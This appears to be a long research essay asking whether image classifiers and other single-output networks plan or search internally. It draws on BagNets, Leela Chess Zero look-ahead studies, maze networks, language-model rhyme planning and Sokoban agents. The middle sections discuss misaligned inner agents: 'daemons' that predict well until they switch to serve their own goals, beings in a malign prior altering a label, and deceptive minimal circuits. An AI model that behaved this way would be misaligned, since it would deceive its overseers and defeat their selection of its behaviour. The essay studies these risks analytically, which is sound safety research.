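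Another commenter on the post replied to the critic with a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding "A" or "B" to the end. After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value that looks random. SHA-256 is designed so that changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1.

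A player can't use a rule of thumb to decide whether "A" or "B" is better, because the hash destroys any pattern linking a move to the result. To choose well, the player has to calculate the result of each possible continuation. The game has only 1,024 possible sequences of moves, so a computer could check them all in an instant.

The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define the term. Later the critic wondered whether the example was weaker than it had seemed, since a network could in the limit memorize the right answers. Memorizing is easy in the version that starts from an empty string, because the 1,024 possible outcomes are always the same. It would be far harder in a one-player version the commenter had also suggested, where a random starting string would give the network new positions every time.

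The hashing game rewards search because inputs that look almost the same have unrelated answers. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, usually keeps its label if someone crops it slightly, brightens it or moves the dog to the left, so what a network learns from one picture carries over to many others. The game shows that some tasks probably need search, but it gives little reason to think that classifying ordinary photographs is one of them.

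Another example from the exchange suggests how practice can replace search. A parent described a child who started each new logic puzzle game with a lot of trial and error, often backtracking. With experience she recognized solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle, but the trial and error returned when the puzzles became harder. An image classifier is in the position of the child when she no longer needed to search, because before anyone uses it, it gets an enormous amount of practice on pictures much like those it will see later.

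### Classifying ImageNet from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how much simple heuristics can achieve on photographs. They built classifiers that cannot process an image as a whole and called them BagNets, after an older technique that treated an image as an unordered bag of small features.

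A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard residual network. It cuts the image into small overlapping patches and processes each one separately, computing 2,048 numbers that describe the patch and, from these, a score for each label. It then averages each label's scores over all the patches and converts the averages to probabilities. The patches' positions therefore don't affect the result, and no patch can change how the network scores another. Brendel and Bethge explain that a linear model like this would find more evidence for "bike" in a picture of five unconnected wheels than in a normal photograph of a bicycle.

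BagNets trained on ImageNet were scored by top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct label is among the network's five most probable ones. They reached 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known deep network from 2012, and 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Earlier bag-of-features methods had reached at most about 75%. The full images were 224 by 224 pixels, so each smaller patch covered about 0.6% of the image and each larger one about 2%.

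The patches that most influenced BagNets' classifications often look like shortcuts. BagNets frequently identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. They recognized book jackets mainly from the text, which led them to mistake T-shirts and websites with writing on them for books. One BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of cucumber pieces in the picture resembled an apple.

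Even the strength of the evidence in each patch mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score for a label with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. With a suitable threshold, the 33-pixel BagNet's top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of its normal level, so it could classify images almost as well just by counting the patches that contained a typical feature.

A BagNet cannot test competing explanations of a whole picture, because its patches never interact before the final average. It could search within a patch, but a few hundred pixels leave little to work out. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that ImageNet offers only a limited reward for search. In terms of the toy model, shared heuristics perform very well on this task.

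### How similar ordinary classifiers are to BagNets

Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work similarly. They first scrambled the layout of images while approximately preserving their textures. People found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a popular classifier, dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%. It seems to have relied mostly on local texture and much less on overall shape. Brendel and Bethge could not run the same comparison on ResNets and other newer designs because the scrambling method does not work for those networks.

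A second test checked whether distant parts of an image interact. The researchers blanked out a set of patches one at a time, added up the effects on the network's score, and compared the sum with the effect of blanking them all out together. In a BagNet, the two results are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they were similar for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

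They also used the BagNets to predict which parts of a picture other networks depended on. After they masked the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet rated most important, the average probability that VGG-16 gave its top label fell to 0.15, while for ResNet-152, a much deeper network, it fell only to 0.37. For both networks, the BagNet located the important areas better than standard methods that had access to the tested network's internals. Ordinary classifiers therefore use many of the same local clues, but the deeper ones also depend on other information.

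That extra something could be larger features, such as the outline of an animal, or combinations of features in a particular arrangement, neither of which requires search. But the experiments cannot rule out search, because they measure how a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs, and whether the network is an optimizer depends on the computation in between. Strong interactions between distant patches might come from a network that compares several interpretations before answering, or from one that has only learned to recognize whole shapes.

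Some image classification tasks could reward search. If a network were trained to label pictures of mazes as "solvable" or "unsolvable", for example, counting local features would help little. Brendel and Bethge suggest designing tasks that local patterns cannot solve, because they think ImageNet alone is not enough to make networks learn how the parts of a scene relate to each other. The low reward for search that they found is a property of photographs and their usual labels, so it may not hold for other tasks that map images to labels.

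A researcher would have to trace the computation inside a trained network to find search directly. Detectors that pass evidence forward from edges to textures to objects would fit the heuristic account. A set of internal candidates, with an objective used to choose among them, would be evidence of search. Tracing one part of a network would not show what the other parts do, particularly on rare or difficult pictures.

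### Short programs and fast programs

The model that training finds depends on inductive biases as well as performance. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is more likely under a bias toward simple solutions and less likely under a bias toward fast ones.

On AXRP, Hubinger explained this by comparing an optimizer with a lookup table, which stores the right response to every input. The table would be much larger than the optimizer but would take almost no time to use, while the optimizer would have to examine options for every input. Programmers face the same choice when they decide whether to store the results of a calculation or repeat it each time.

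If the input were the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, a table listing the best response to every possible input would need 1,048,576 entries. A program that found the best response by search might fit on a page. If training strongly favored short descriptions, it would tend to produce the program.

Several features of ordinary training favour compact solutions. Developers may penalize large parameters, or make a network use the same parameters at every position in an image, so it does not have to learn to recognize an eye separately in each corner. A network's limited size also pushes it to use its parameters efficiently. Hubinger and colleagues add that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without an explicit penalty.

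But compression does not require search. According to the paper, a classifier trained on random noise would have nothing to compress, since the labels would follow no pattern. Photographs contain many patterns, and a hierarchy of shared feature detectors compresses them effectively. Search would make the network simpler only if it replaced more stored information than it added.

This is likely in a maze, because "reach the exit" is a short objective that replaces a long list of turns. Nobody knows a comparably short definition of "cat". A classifier that searched would still need to store what cats look like to evaluate its candidates, as well as the search procedure itself. The best case for search is that general knowledge of shape and lighting might replace many separate detectors. For example, a program that could render a chair from any angle and compare the result with the photograph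 might be shorter than one with a detector for every view. The digit classifier worked roughly like this, but its designers built the search into it.

It is also unclear what counts as simple for a neural network. Filan asked whether search would be simple if measured by the size of a network's parameters or by its number of layers, and Hubinger said he did not know. Theorists often use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but it cannot be computed in general. Hubinger mentioned evidence that it is related to the biases of neural networks, but said the actual biases of gradient descent are more complicated.

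He did think a basic search could be built into a plain network with enough layers, because early layers could create several options and later ones could refine them. Depth matters because a wide, shallow network can do a lot of calculation in parallel but has few steps in which to build on earlier results. A standard classifier has a fixed number of layers, so any search has to fit within them. It also keeps nothing from one image to the next. Hubinger and colleagues argue that being able to save and recall information favours mesa-optimization, since it gives a system more time to finish a long computation.

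More computation during training may make mesa-optimization more likely, unlike a limit on the trained network's computation, which has the opposite effect. On AXRP, Hubinger suggested that continuing to train after a network fits its data may let gradient descent find simpler solutions, which he thought were more likely to be mesa-optimizers. He acknowledged that developers generally do not train that far past convergence.

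Filan raised a problem with relying on speed for safety. If an optimizer would behave dangerously, a fast lookup table that copied all its responses would be just as dangerous, even though it never searched. Hubinger answered that training was very unlikely to find such a table, because the table would have to store the results of a complex optimization even for situations that never came up in training. His reply is plausible for complicated plans but less reassuring about simple mistakes, which a few bad heuristics can easily reproduce.

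### The shortest program with no time limit

Taken to an extreme, the preference for short programs might produce an agent even on a simple prediction task. This extreme is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It discards programs that disagree with the data so far and gives each remaining program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. No real computer could carry out the method, because it sets no limit on how long a program may run.

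In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that had predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might return what he called a daemon, a system that reasons about consequences and happens to be motivated to predict well, for instance because it has realized that only good predictors survive the selection. In different circumstances, it might replace honest predictions with ones that serve its own goals. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem in general, but he was "pretty convinced" that it was one for Solomonoff induction.

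A short program can contain an agent this elaborate because it does not have to describe the agent directly. Suppose the task is to predict the next label in a long list of labelled pictures. A program could specify simple laws of physics and simulate billions of years, until intelligent beings evolved. If these beings worked out that someone was using their world to make predictions, they could make it output the correct labels, then later change an important one for their own purposes. The program would contain only the laws of physics and instructions for reading off the answer, however complex the beings were.

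This is often called the malign prior argument because the problem comes from the weights the method gives to programs before it sees any data. For the argument to work, the program containing the beings must be short enough to get a weight comparable to those of programs that simply predict the labels. That is a demanding requirement, since the instructions for finding the right output in an entire simulated world could be long. The beings would also have to know enough about the task to get every label right.

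Where it does work, a narrow task offers no protection. The beings can evolve even if labelling pictures requires no intelligence, because the method will consider any program, and some short programs create intelligence as a by-product. Christiano described the intuitive cause of the problem as "too much compute".

An ordinary image classifier does far too little computation to simulate a world, since it performs a fixed set of calculations for each picture and then stops. Gradient descent also adjusts one network step by step and never compares all possible programs. So the malign prior argument gives little reason to worry about existing classifiers. But it does suggest that part of their safety comes from their limited computation, and that having a simple task would not be enough without that limit.

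### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

If too much computation causes the problem, selecting for as little computation as possible might remove it. Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates. Each gate does one small operation, so the number of gates measures the total computation.

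He suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a daemon. A daemon must do extra reasoning to decide whether predicting well serves its goals. As long as predicting well does serve them, a circuit without this reasoning would make the same predictions with fewer gates. It also couldn't later start predicting badly to serve a goal of its own.

The intuition is hard to prove. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and Christiano expected to need better concepts. The natural proof would also show how to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one without it. But the daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled together with the useful calculations, as in deliberately encrypted software, that no efficient method could separate them.

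The smallest circuit also differs somewhat from the fastest program in Hubinger's comparison. A lookup table is fast because a program can jump to the right entry, but a circuit needs gates for every entry, even the unused ones. Minimizing the number of gates therefore penalizes large tables as well as long searches. Minimizing a circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, penalizes tables much less. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither kind of minimal circuit could be a mesa-optimizer, but they called this speculative.

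Hubinger (2019) then argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that a minimal circuit can be deceptive under certain conditions. He begins with a set of natural tasks for which the fastest solution is to do some machine learning to find a good policy for whichever task comes up. If that learning produces a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks, he concludes, there must be a natural task whose minimal circuit also behaves deceptively. The circuit is as small as possible, but it runs a learning process that can have the same problem small circuits were supposed to avoid. For example, if that process searched for the simplest program that performed well, it would reintroduce a preference for short programs inside a circuit chosen for doing little work.

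The argument is conditional, so it shows that we cannot assume minimizing computation is safe for every task, but not that any particular minimal circuit is deceptive. Its practical relevance is limited because gradient descent does not look for the smallest circuit. Developers choose the size of a network before training, and a standard classifier does the same number of calculations whatever its parameters are. Christiano had already said that the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, and that he valued it as practice for harder problems.

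Hubinger's first condition is also doubtful for ordinary image classification. Learning while running could be the fastest solution if a network had to handle tasks it had not been trained on, but a classifier with a fixed set of labels has already learned to recognize them during training.

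## Whether giving a single output rules out planning

An image classifier seems unable to plan because it gives only one answer. Planning means choosing a step in light of later steps, and a network that has labelled a photograph "cat" has no later steps to take. If this argument works, it applies to any model that gives a single output, whatever its task.

A more careful version appeared in *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A misaligned subagent is an agent that runs inside a larger program and has goals that differ from the criterion used to select that program in training. For example, a program might predict people's actions by simulating them accurately, and the simulated people would care about many things besides accurate prediction. The anonymous writer claimed that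 a classifier is very unlikely to contain such a subagent unless the classifier models interactions through time at a significant level of complexity, either directly or as part of a subtask.

The writer defined an agent broadly, as anything that turns an input and an internal state into an output and a new internal state, so even plants and bacteria count. Keeping an internal state only helps if earlier inputs are a good guide to what will happen or what to do next, and unrelated photographs are not. The writer concluded that a classifier would rarely contain an agent unless an important subtask involved a series of closely related inputs. Such a subtask, like understanding a video, would usually require modelling how things change over time.

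A commenter objected that an agent might be the simpler solution even if its memory were useless, an argument much like Hubinger's about compression. The commenter added that every task has agent-like solutions, such as a program that creates an agent, asks it to classify the picture and passes on its answer. The writer agreed that such programs exist but thought training was unlikely to find them, since a function that does one thing should be easier to find than one that does the same thing and something else. The writer's intuition seems better for ordinary photographs, for the same reason that search is unlikely to make a classifier simpler.

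According to the post, a classifier that gives a single output could still contain an agent if finding the right label required modelling a series of events. A chess network that picks its move in one forward pass is a good test of whether giving a single output rules out planning.

### Choosing a chess move in one pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The network can also play without the search. It receives the board as an 8 by 8 grid, with a separate layer for each type of piece, and assigns a probability to every legal move. Formally, this is classification, where the input is a grid similar to a small image and the labels are the possible moves.

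Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

A network could conceivably play this well by recognizing patterns on the current board. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela also used look-ahead, meaning that it represents later moves and uses them to choose its current one. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next turn.

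"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. It excluded easy puzzles, in which a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to one of the moves the player had to find. It kept only those in which the chess network Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise it would be unclear which third move Leela should expect. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

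In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who has not noticed the rook move. Such sacrifices are common in the final set. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. The results therefore apply to positions that the researchers chose because they seemed to require look-ahead, and may not describe how Leela usually plays.

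### Finding the third move inside the network

Leela is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues did this using activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example by adding a pawn, and chose an alteration that spoiled Leela's original move but barely changed the weaker network's output. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If Leela gave the right move a much lower probability, that square must have held information Leela was using.

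They measured confidence by the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives it. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares without a special role averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. In the example, h4 therefore matters to Leela's choice of a knight move to g6, because a rook can land on h4 two turns later.

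The next experiment looked at how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through attention heads, and Leela has 360 of them. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. The researchers set the number controlling that connection to zero. It is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

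Other heads connect squares according to how pieces move. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked information from leaving its landing square through the rook heads, so that the network could represent the move but not what the rook would do from there. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the type of piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

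Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. On puzzles they had kept out of its training, the probe predicted the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A similar probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself.

The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses. The interventions show that Leela does use what the probe found, at least in these puzzles. This refutes the claim that a model with one output has nothing to plan. Leela outputs only its probabilities for the current turn, and the version in these experiments receives only the current board, so it carries nothing over from earlier turns. It can still choose a better first move by representing the third, even though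 it will never play the third move in the same forward pass.

### Following one line and comparing several

A network can look ahead without searching through alternatives. Jenner explained in the post announcing *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the experiments covered only puzzles with one clearly best line. They show that Leela represents moves along that line, but not that it compares different lines. In principle, a network could follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line turned out badly. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence of this.

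Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to puzzles with longer solutions and found information in Leela about the fifth and seventh moves. He counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. A probe predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though better than on a random network, and Cruz described that move as close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The head in layer 12 that carried information back from the third move also did so from the fifth. It responded to certain patterns of landing squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests that Leela can reuse the same mechanism at different depths.

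To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. When he disrupted the landing square of the third move in one line, the network often shifted toward the first move of the other. Leela therefore has information about the future of both options. This result is closer to search than anything in the original experiments, but Cruz acknowledged that he could not definitively tell whether it was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

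Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the activity of a newer Leela network into many simpler features, such as one that detects the player's own pawns. They then found the 100 features that most affected each candidate move. The sets for the two leading moves overlapped by 7% on average. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, compared with 2% for the rival move's features. The network seems to work on different candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction until the end.

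A search could work this way, but the design of Leela's output stage is a simpler explanation for some of the separation. That stage calculates each move's score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, so moves between different squares would tend to depend on different features even if the network did no searching. Lin and colleagues describe the parallel pathways as consistent with this part of the architecture.

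Their main example also shows how much the process can differ from a conventional search. White could give checkmate immediately, but the network assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for its top choice. When the researchers switched off the feature that detected a white pawn on a square seemingly unrelated to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. A program that tried each legal move and checked whether it ended the game would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

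### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, traced how the network's move emerges layer by layer. They passed its internal state after each layer directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move it favoured at that point. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the network first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move by layer 12. It chose the correct knight sacrifice only in the final output.

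Most of Leela's playing strength appears in the late layers. When the researchers ran a tournament using each layer's top-ranked moves, the network's rating was about 990 after layer 5, 1,120 after layer 11 and 2,270 at the end. Through the middle layers, the ranking of possible moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking, so the later layers do more than refine an early choice of move.

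For some puzzles, the correct answer appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and blocking the connection from the third move to the first still reduced the probability of the right answer.

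The look-ahead was apparently working, but something later in the network was overriding it. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela played a quiet move instead of the solution, which usually involved a sacrifice. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved.

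These results make it harder to call Leela a mesa-optimizer. Leela has a second output that estimates each side's chances of winning, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. So Leela does not simply choose the move that maximizes this estimate, which is the nearest thing it has to an explicit objective. Look-ahead seems to be one influence on the move, competing with heuristics that usually produce good moves.

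Jenner had already doubted that Leela contains the kind of search that worries safety researchers. In his post, he wrote that any search it does is probably specific to chess and relies heavily on rules of thumb, with no compact representation of the goal of winning that someone could replace with another goal. He expected this but had not looked for such a representation directly.

### The case for pattern recognition

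One reader of Jenner's post doubted that the network was looking ahead at all and suggested that it had learned patterns several moves long. For example, moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. To recognize this pattern, a network would need to detect whether the rook or queen could reach its square on the h-file, so that square would causally affect its choice of move even if it never calculated a sequence of moves.

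The reader later tested this idea on chess problems by human composers, which tend to have surprising solutions and differ from the positions in Leela's training. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of them. Long checkmates should be harder to calculate than short ones, but Leela did better on the longer ones. It estimated White's winning chances at around 40% on the problems it solved, however long the solution was, and around 30% on those it failed. If it had calculated a forced checkmate, its estimate should have been close to 100%.

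A co-author of the paper replied that the problems might be so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move happened to look natural. The original study had tried to exclude lucky guesses by removing puzzles in which a weak network found the move. The co-author also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

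The two sets of results are compatible. Leela may use look-ahead in some sharp positions that resemble its training data and rely on patterns in strange ones. The reader concluded similarly that Leela relied mostly on pattern recognition, though a look-ahead mechanism might occasionally contribute. There may also be no sharp boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition. Cruz's results suggest a mechanism that handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in a similar way. Such a mechanism is more general than a memorized combination but much less general than a search program.

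Leela's present move depends on future moves under either description, so which one is better matters little for the claim about single outputs. It matters much more for mesa-optimization, because recognizing a long pattern does not require a set of candidates or an objective.

### Labels that came from a search

Leela's training complicates the comparison with image classifiers. Jenner and colleagues studied a version trained with supervised learning, but its labels came from tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the newer network that Lin and colleagues used also learned by imitating recorded search results, rather than through an online reinforcement learning loop.

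For each position, the search records how often it explored each legal move. If it made 800 visits and 600 of them went to a knight move, the training target for that move is 0.75. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a),$$

where π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. In ordinary image classification, π is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others, which turns this into the usual cross-entropy loss.

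Training therefore rewarded Leela for reproducing a planner's conclusions. The training data included only the final shares, not the lines that the search had explored, so the network had to develop its own way of reaching similar answers. It might have learned less look-ahead from labels that didn't come from a planner. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained another strong network that plays in one pass, but it doesn't settle this question because it learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that also searches.

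Using only supervised learning may not avoid planning, because the labels can come from a system that plans. Leela's training data came from games that a searching system played against itself, so the labels contained the results of a sequential process. A developer who checked only the final training stage would see examples, correct answers and a classification loss, but not the search behind the labels.

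### Mazes and the number of steps

Mazes allow a test without a searching opponent or a series of actions. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) describes networks trained on pictures of mazes. Each network labels all the pixels together as on or off the route between the start and the end, and never moves through the maze.

The researchers compared feed-forward networks, which pass the picture through a stack of different blocks, with recurrent networks, which use one block repeatedly. The two performed almost equally well at the same effective depth, counting each reuse of the block as more layers. They tested depths up to 44 layers, and deeper networks generally did better. Eight layers are enough for information to travel across a small maze and twelve for a large one, so the benefit of extra depth suggests that solving the maze takes additional steps even after information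 has crossed it.

A simple maze-solving method shows why. It fills in every dead-end square except the start and finish, which creates new dead ends, and repeats until only the route remains. Each step needs only local information, but the steps must happen in order, so a blind alley twelve squares long takes twelve rounds to fill. A network that used this method with only eight rounds would fail on that alley, however many parameters each round had.

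A recurrent network can run for more iterations than it did in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues trained such networks on small mazes with 20 iterations, then tested them on larger mazes. With the same parameters, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes after 20 iterations and more than 70% after 25.

Bansal and colleagues took this much further in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). They trained a network on 9-by-9 mazes with 30 iterations, and it then solved an extremely large maze using 10,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. An important part of the design was "recall", which gives the network the original picture again at every iteration. Without recall, the network has to keep everything it needs about the maze in its internal state, where an error could permanently destroy the information.

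They tested this by running the network for 50 iterations on one maze, then replacing its internal state with the state it had reached on a different maze. Networks with recall recovered and achieved near-perfect accuracy, while those without it could not. This closely resembles Flint's behavioural test for an optimizing system, which is whether a process returns to its target after a disturbance. By that standard, the maze network with recall probably counts as an optimizing system. The 2019 definition is harder to satisfy, because a network that just filled in dead ends would recover from the same disturbance without comparing any routes.

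The networks have also not learned a fully general way to find routes. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) tested Bansal's network and another design on mazes of up to 99 by 99 squares. Both did well on larger mazes if they had enough iterations. But they did worse when the starting point could open onto more passages than it did in the training mazes, and extra iterations did not help. A general route-finding program would not be affected by this change, so the networks must have relied on a regularity in their training mazes.

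The experiments distinguish memory between inputs from memory within a single input, which the 2018 post's argument treats as the same thing. A maze network has no use for memory of earlier pictures, because each maze is unrelated to the last, but it benefits greatly from keeping a partial solution to the current maze and working on it further. One input can therefore produce a long sequence of internal states, each closely related to the one before. A standard image classifier can do something similar across its layers. The fixed number of layers limits how long its plans could be but does not rule out short ones, since Leela represents several future moves with only 15 layers.

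### Words that depend on later words

Language models are another test case, because their basic training is also a form of classification. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Even when it writes a long text, it chooses one token at a time from that fixed list.

A rhyme can show whether such a model prepares for later words. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the researchers found an internal feature for "rabbit" that affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When they intervened on the planned word, the model ended the line differently and changed the earlier words to fit.

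Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning requires an internal representation of a later word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and it must also affect the words before it, which they call backward planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning. Finding the later word with a probe is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its future outputs even though it has nothing to plan.

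Other recent work on rhymes sets similar standards. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a location in the network as a causally active planning site only if replacing its contents with those from a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme. To test for backward planning, *What's the plan?* (2026) removes the last word of a line and checks whether the words before it make the model more likely to produce the planned rhyme again.

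The simplest of Hanna and Ameisen's own experiments needs only one output. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off its features for the planned noun made it worse at this, and strengthening the same features where models had failed often corrected the error. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a classification, and the model made it using a noun that was not yet in the text.

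Longer plans were much rarer. The researchers asked the models to complete 985 rhyming couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. By changing features at the end of the first line, they could redirect the larger models to a new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. The models usually seemed to write most of the second line without a particular ending, then retrieve the required sound near the end of the line.

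The difference from Claude may be due to size, since planning in the Qwen models increased with scale and the largest that Hanna and Ameisen examined in this way had 14 billion parameters. They suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. They also found different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, which suggests that these models learn to plan for one kind of problem at a time rather than acquiring a general planner. These results cannot be attributed to next-word prediction alone, because chat models usually receive further training.

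### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban, by contrast, is a fully sequential task. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

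They found internal representations of plans that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions, and changing these plans changed what the agent did. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. The agent's method strongly resembled a parallel bidirectional search, which works forward from the present position and backward from the goal at the same time. Jenner and colleagues note that Taufeeque and colleagues independently found look-ahead in recurrent networks that play Sokoban.

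The evidence for the Sokoban agent comes closer to showing search than the evidence for Leela does, and the agent learned from rewards instead of imitating a search program. This supports Hubinger's view that reinforcement learning is more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. But we shouldn't attribute the whole difference to the training method, because the Sokoban agent was also recurrent and acted many times in the same level. It could continue working on a plan from one step to the next, whereas Leela has to finish in 15 layers.

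### When the right label depends on consequences

A promising explanation for where researchers have found planning is that it helps when the right answer depends on working out consequences, whether or not the model has to act on them. The number of outputs does not explain where they have found it.

| Task | Outputs for each problem | What the right answer depends on | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
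| Choosing a chess move | One | Later moves by both players | Look-ahead in difficult puzzles |
| Marking the route in a maze | One set of pixel labels | A long chain of connected squares | More steps solve larger mazes, by an unknown method |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | One | A noun that has not yet appeared | Features for the noun affect the article in larger models |
| Playing Sokoban | Many | Later pushes | Plans that affect actions and resemble search |
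| Naming the object in a photograph | One | What the picture shows | Local features give high accuracy without any search |

Moving a single pawn can change the value of a chess position, because it may open an escape square for the king three moves later. The altered puzzles in Jenner's experiments depended on this property. Small changes to a photograph of a cat, however, rarely affect its label, and the label doesn't depend on what the cat does next. A network that worked out what would happen after the photograph was taken would use extra computation without becoming more accurate.

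Mazes suggest a small correction to the 2018 post, which tied subagents to modelling interactions through time. A network solving a maze from a still picture needs many steps in a definite order, so a long chain of reasoning may be useful even when the task involves no events. However, a network that reasons about walls and passages is still far from being an agent with goals.

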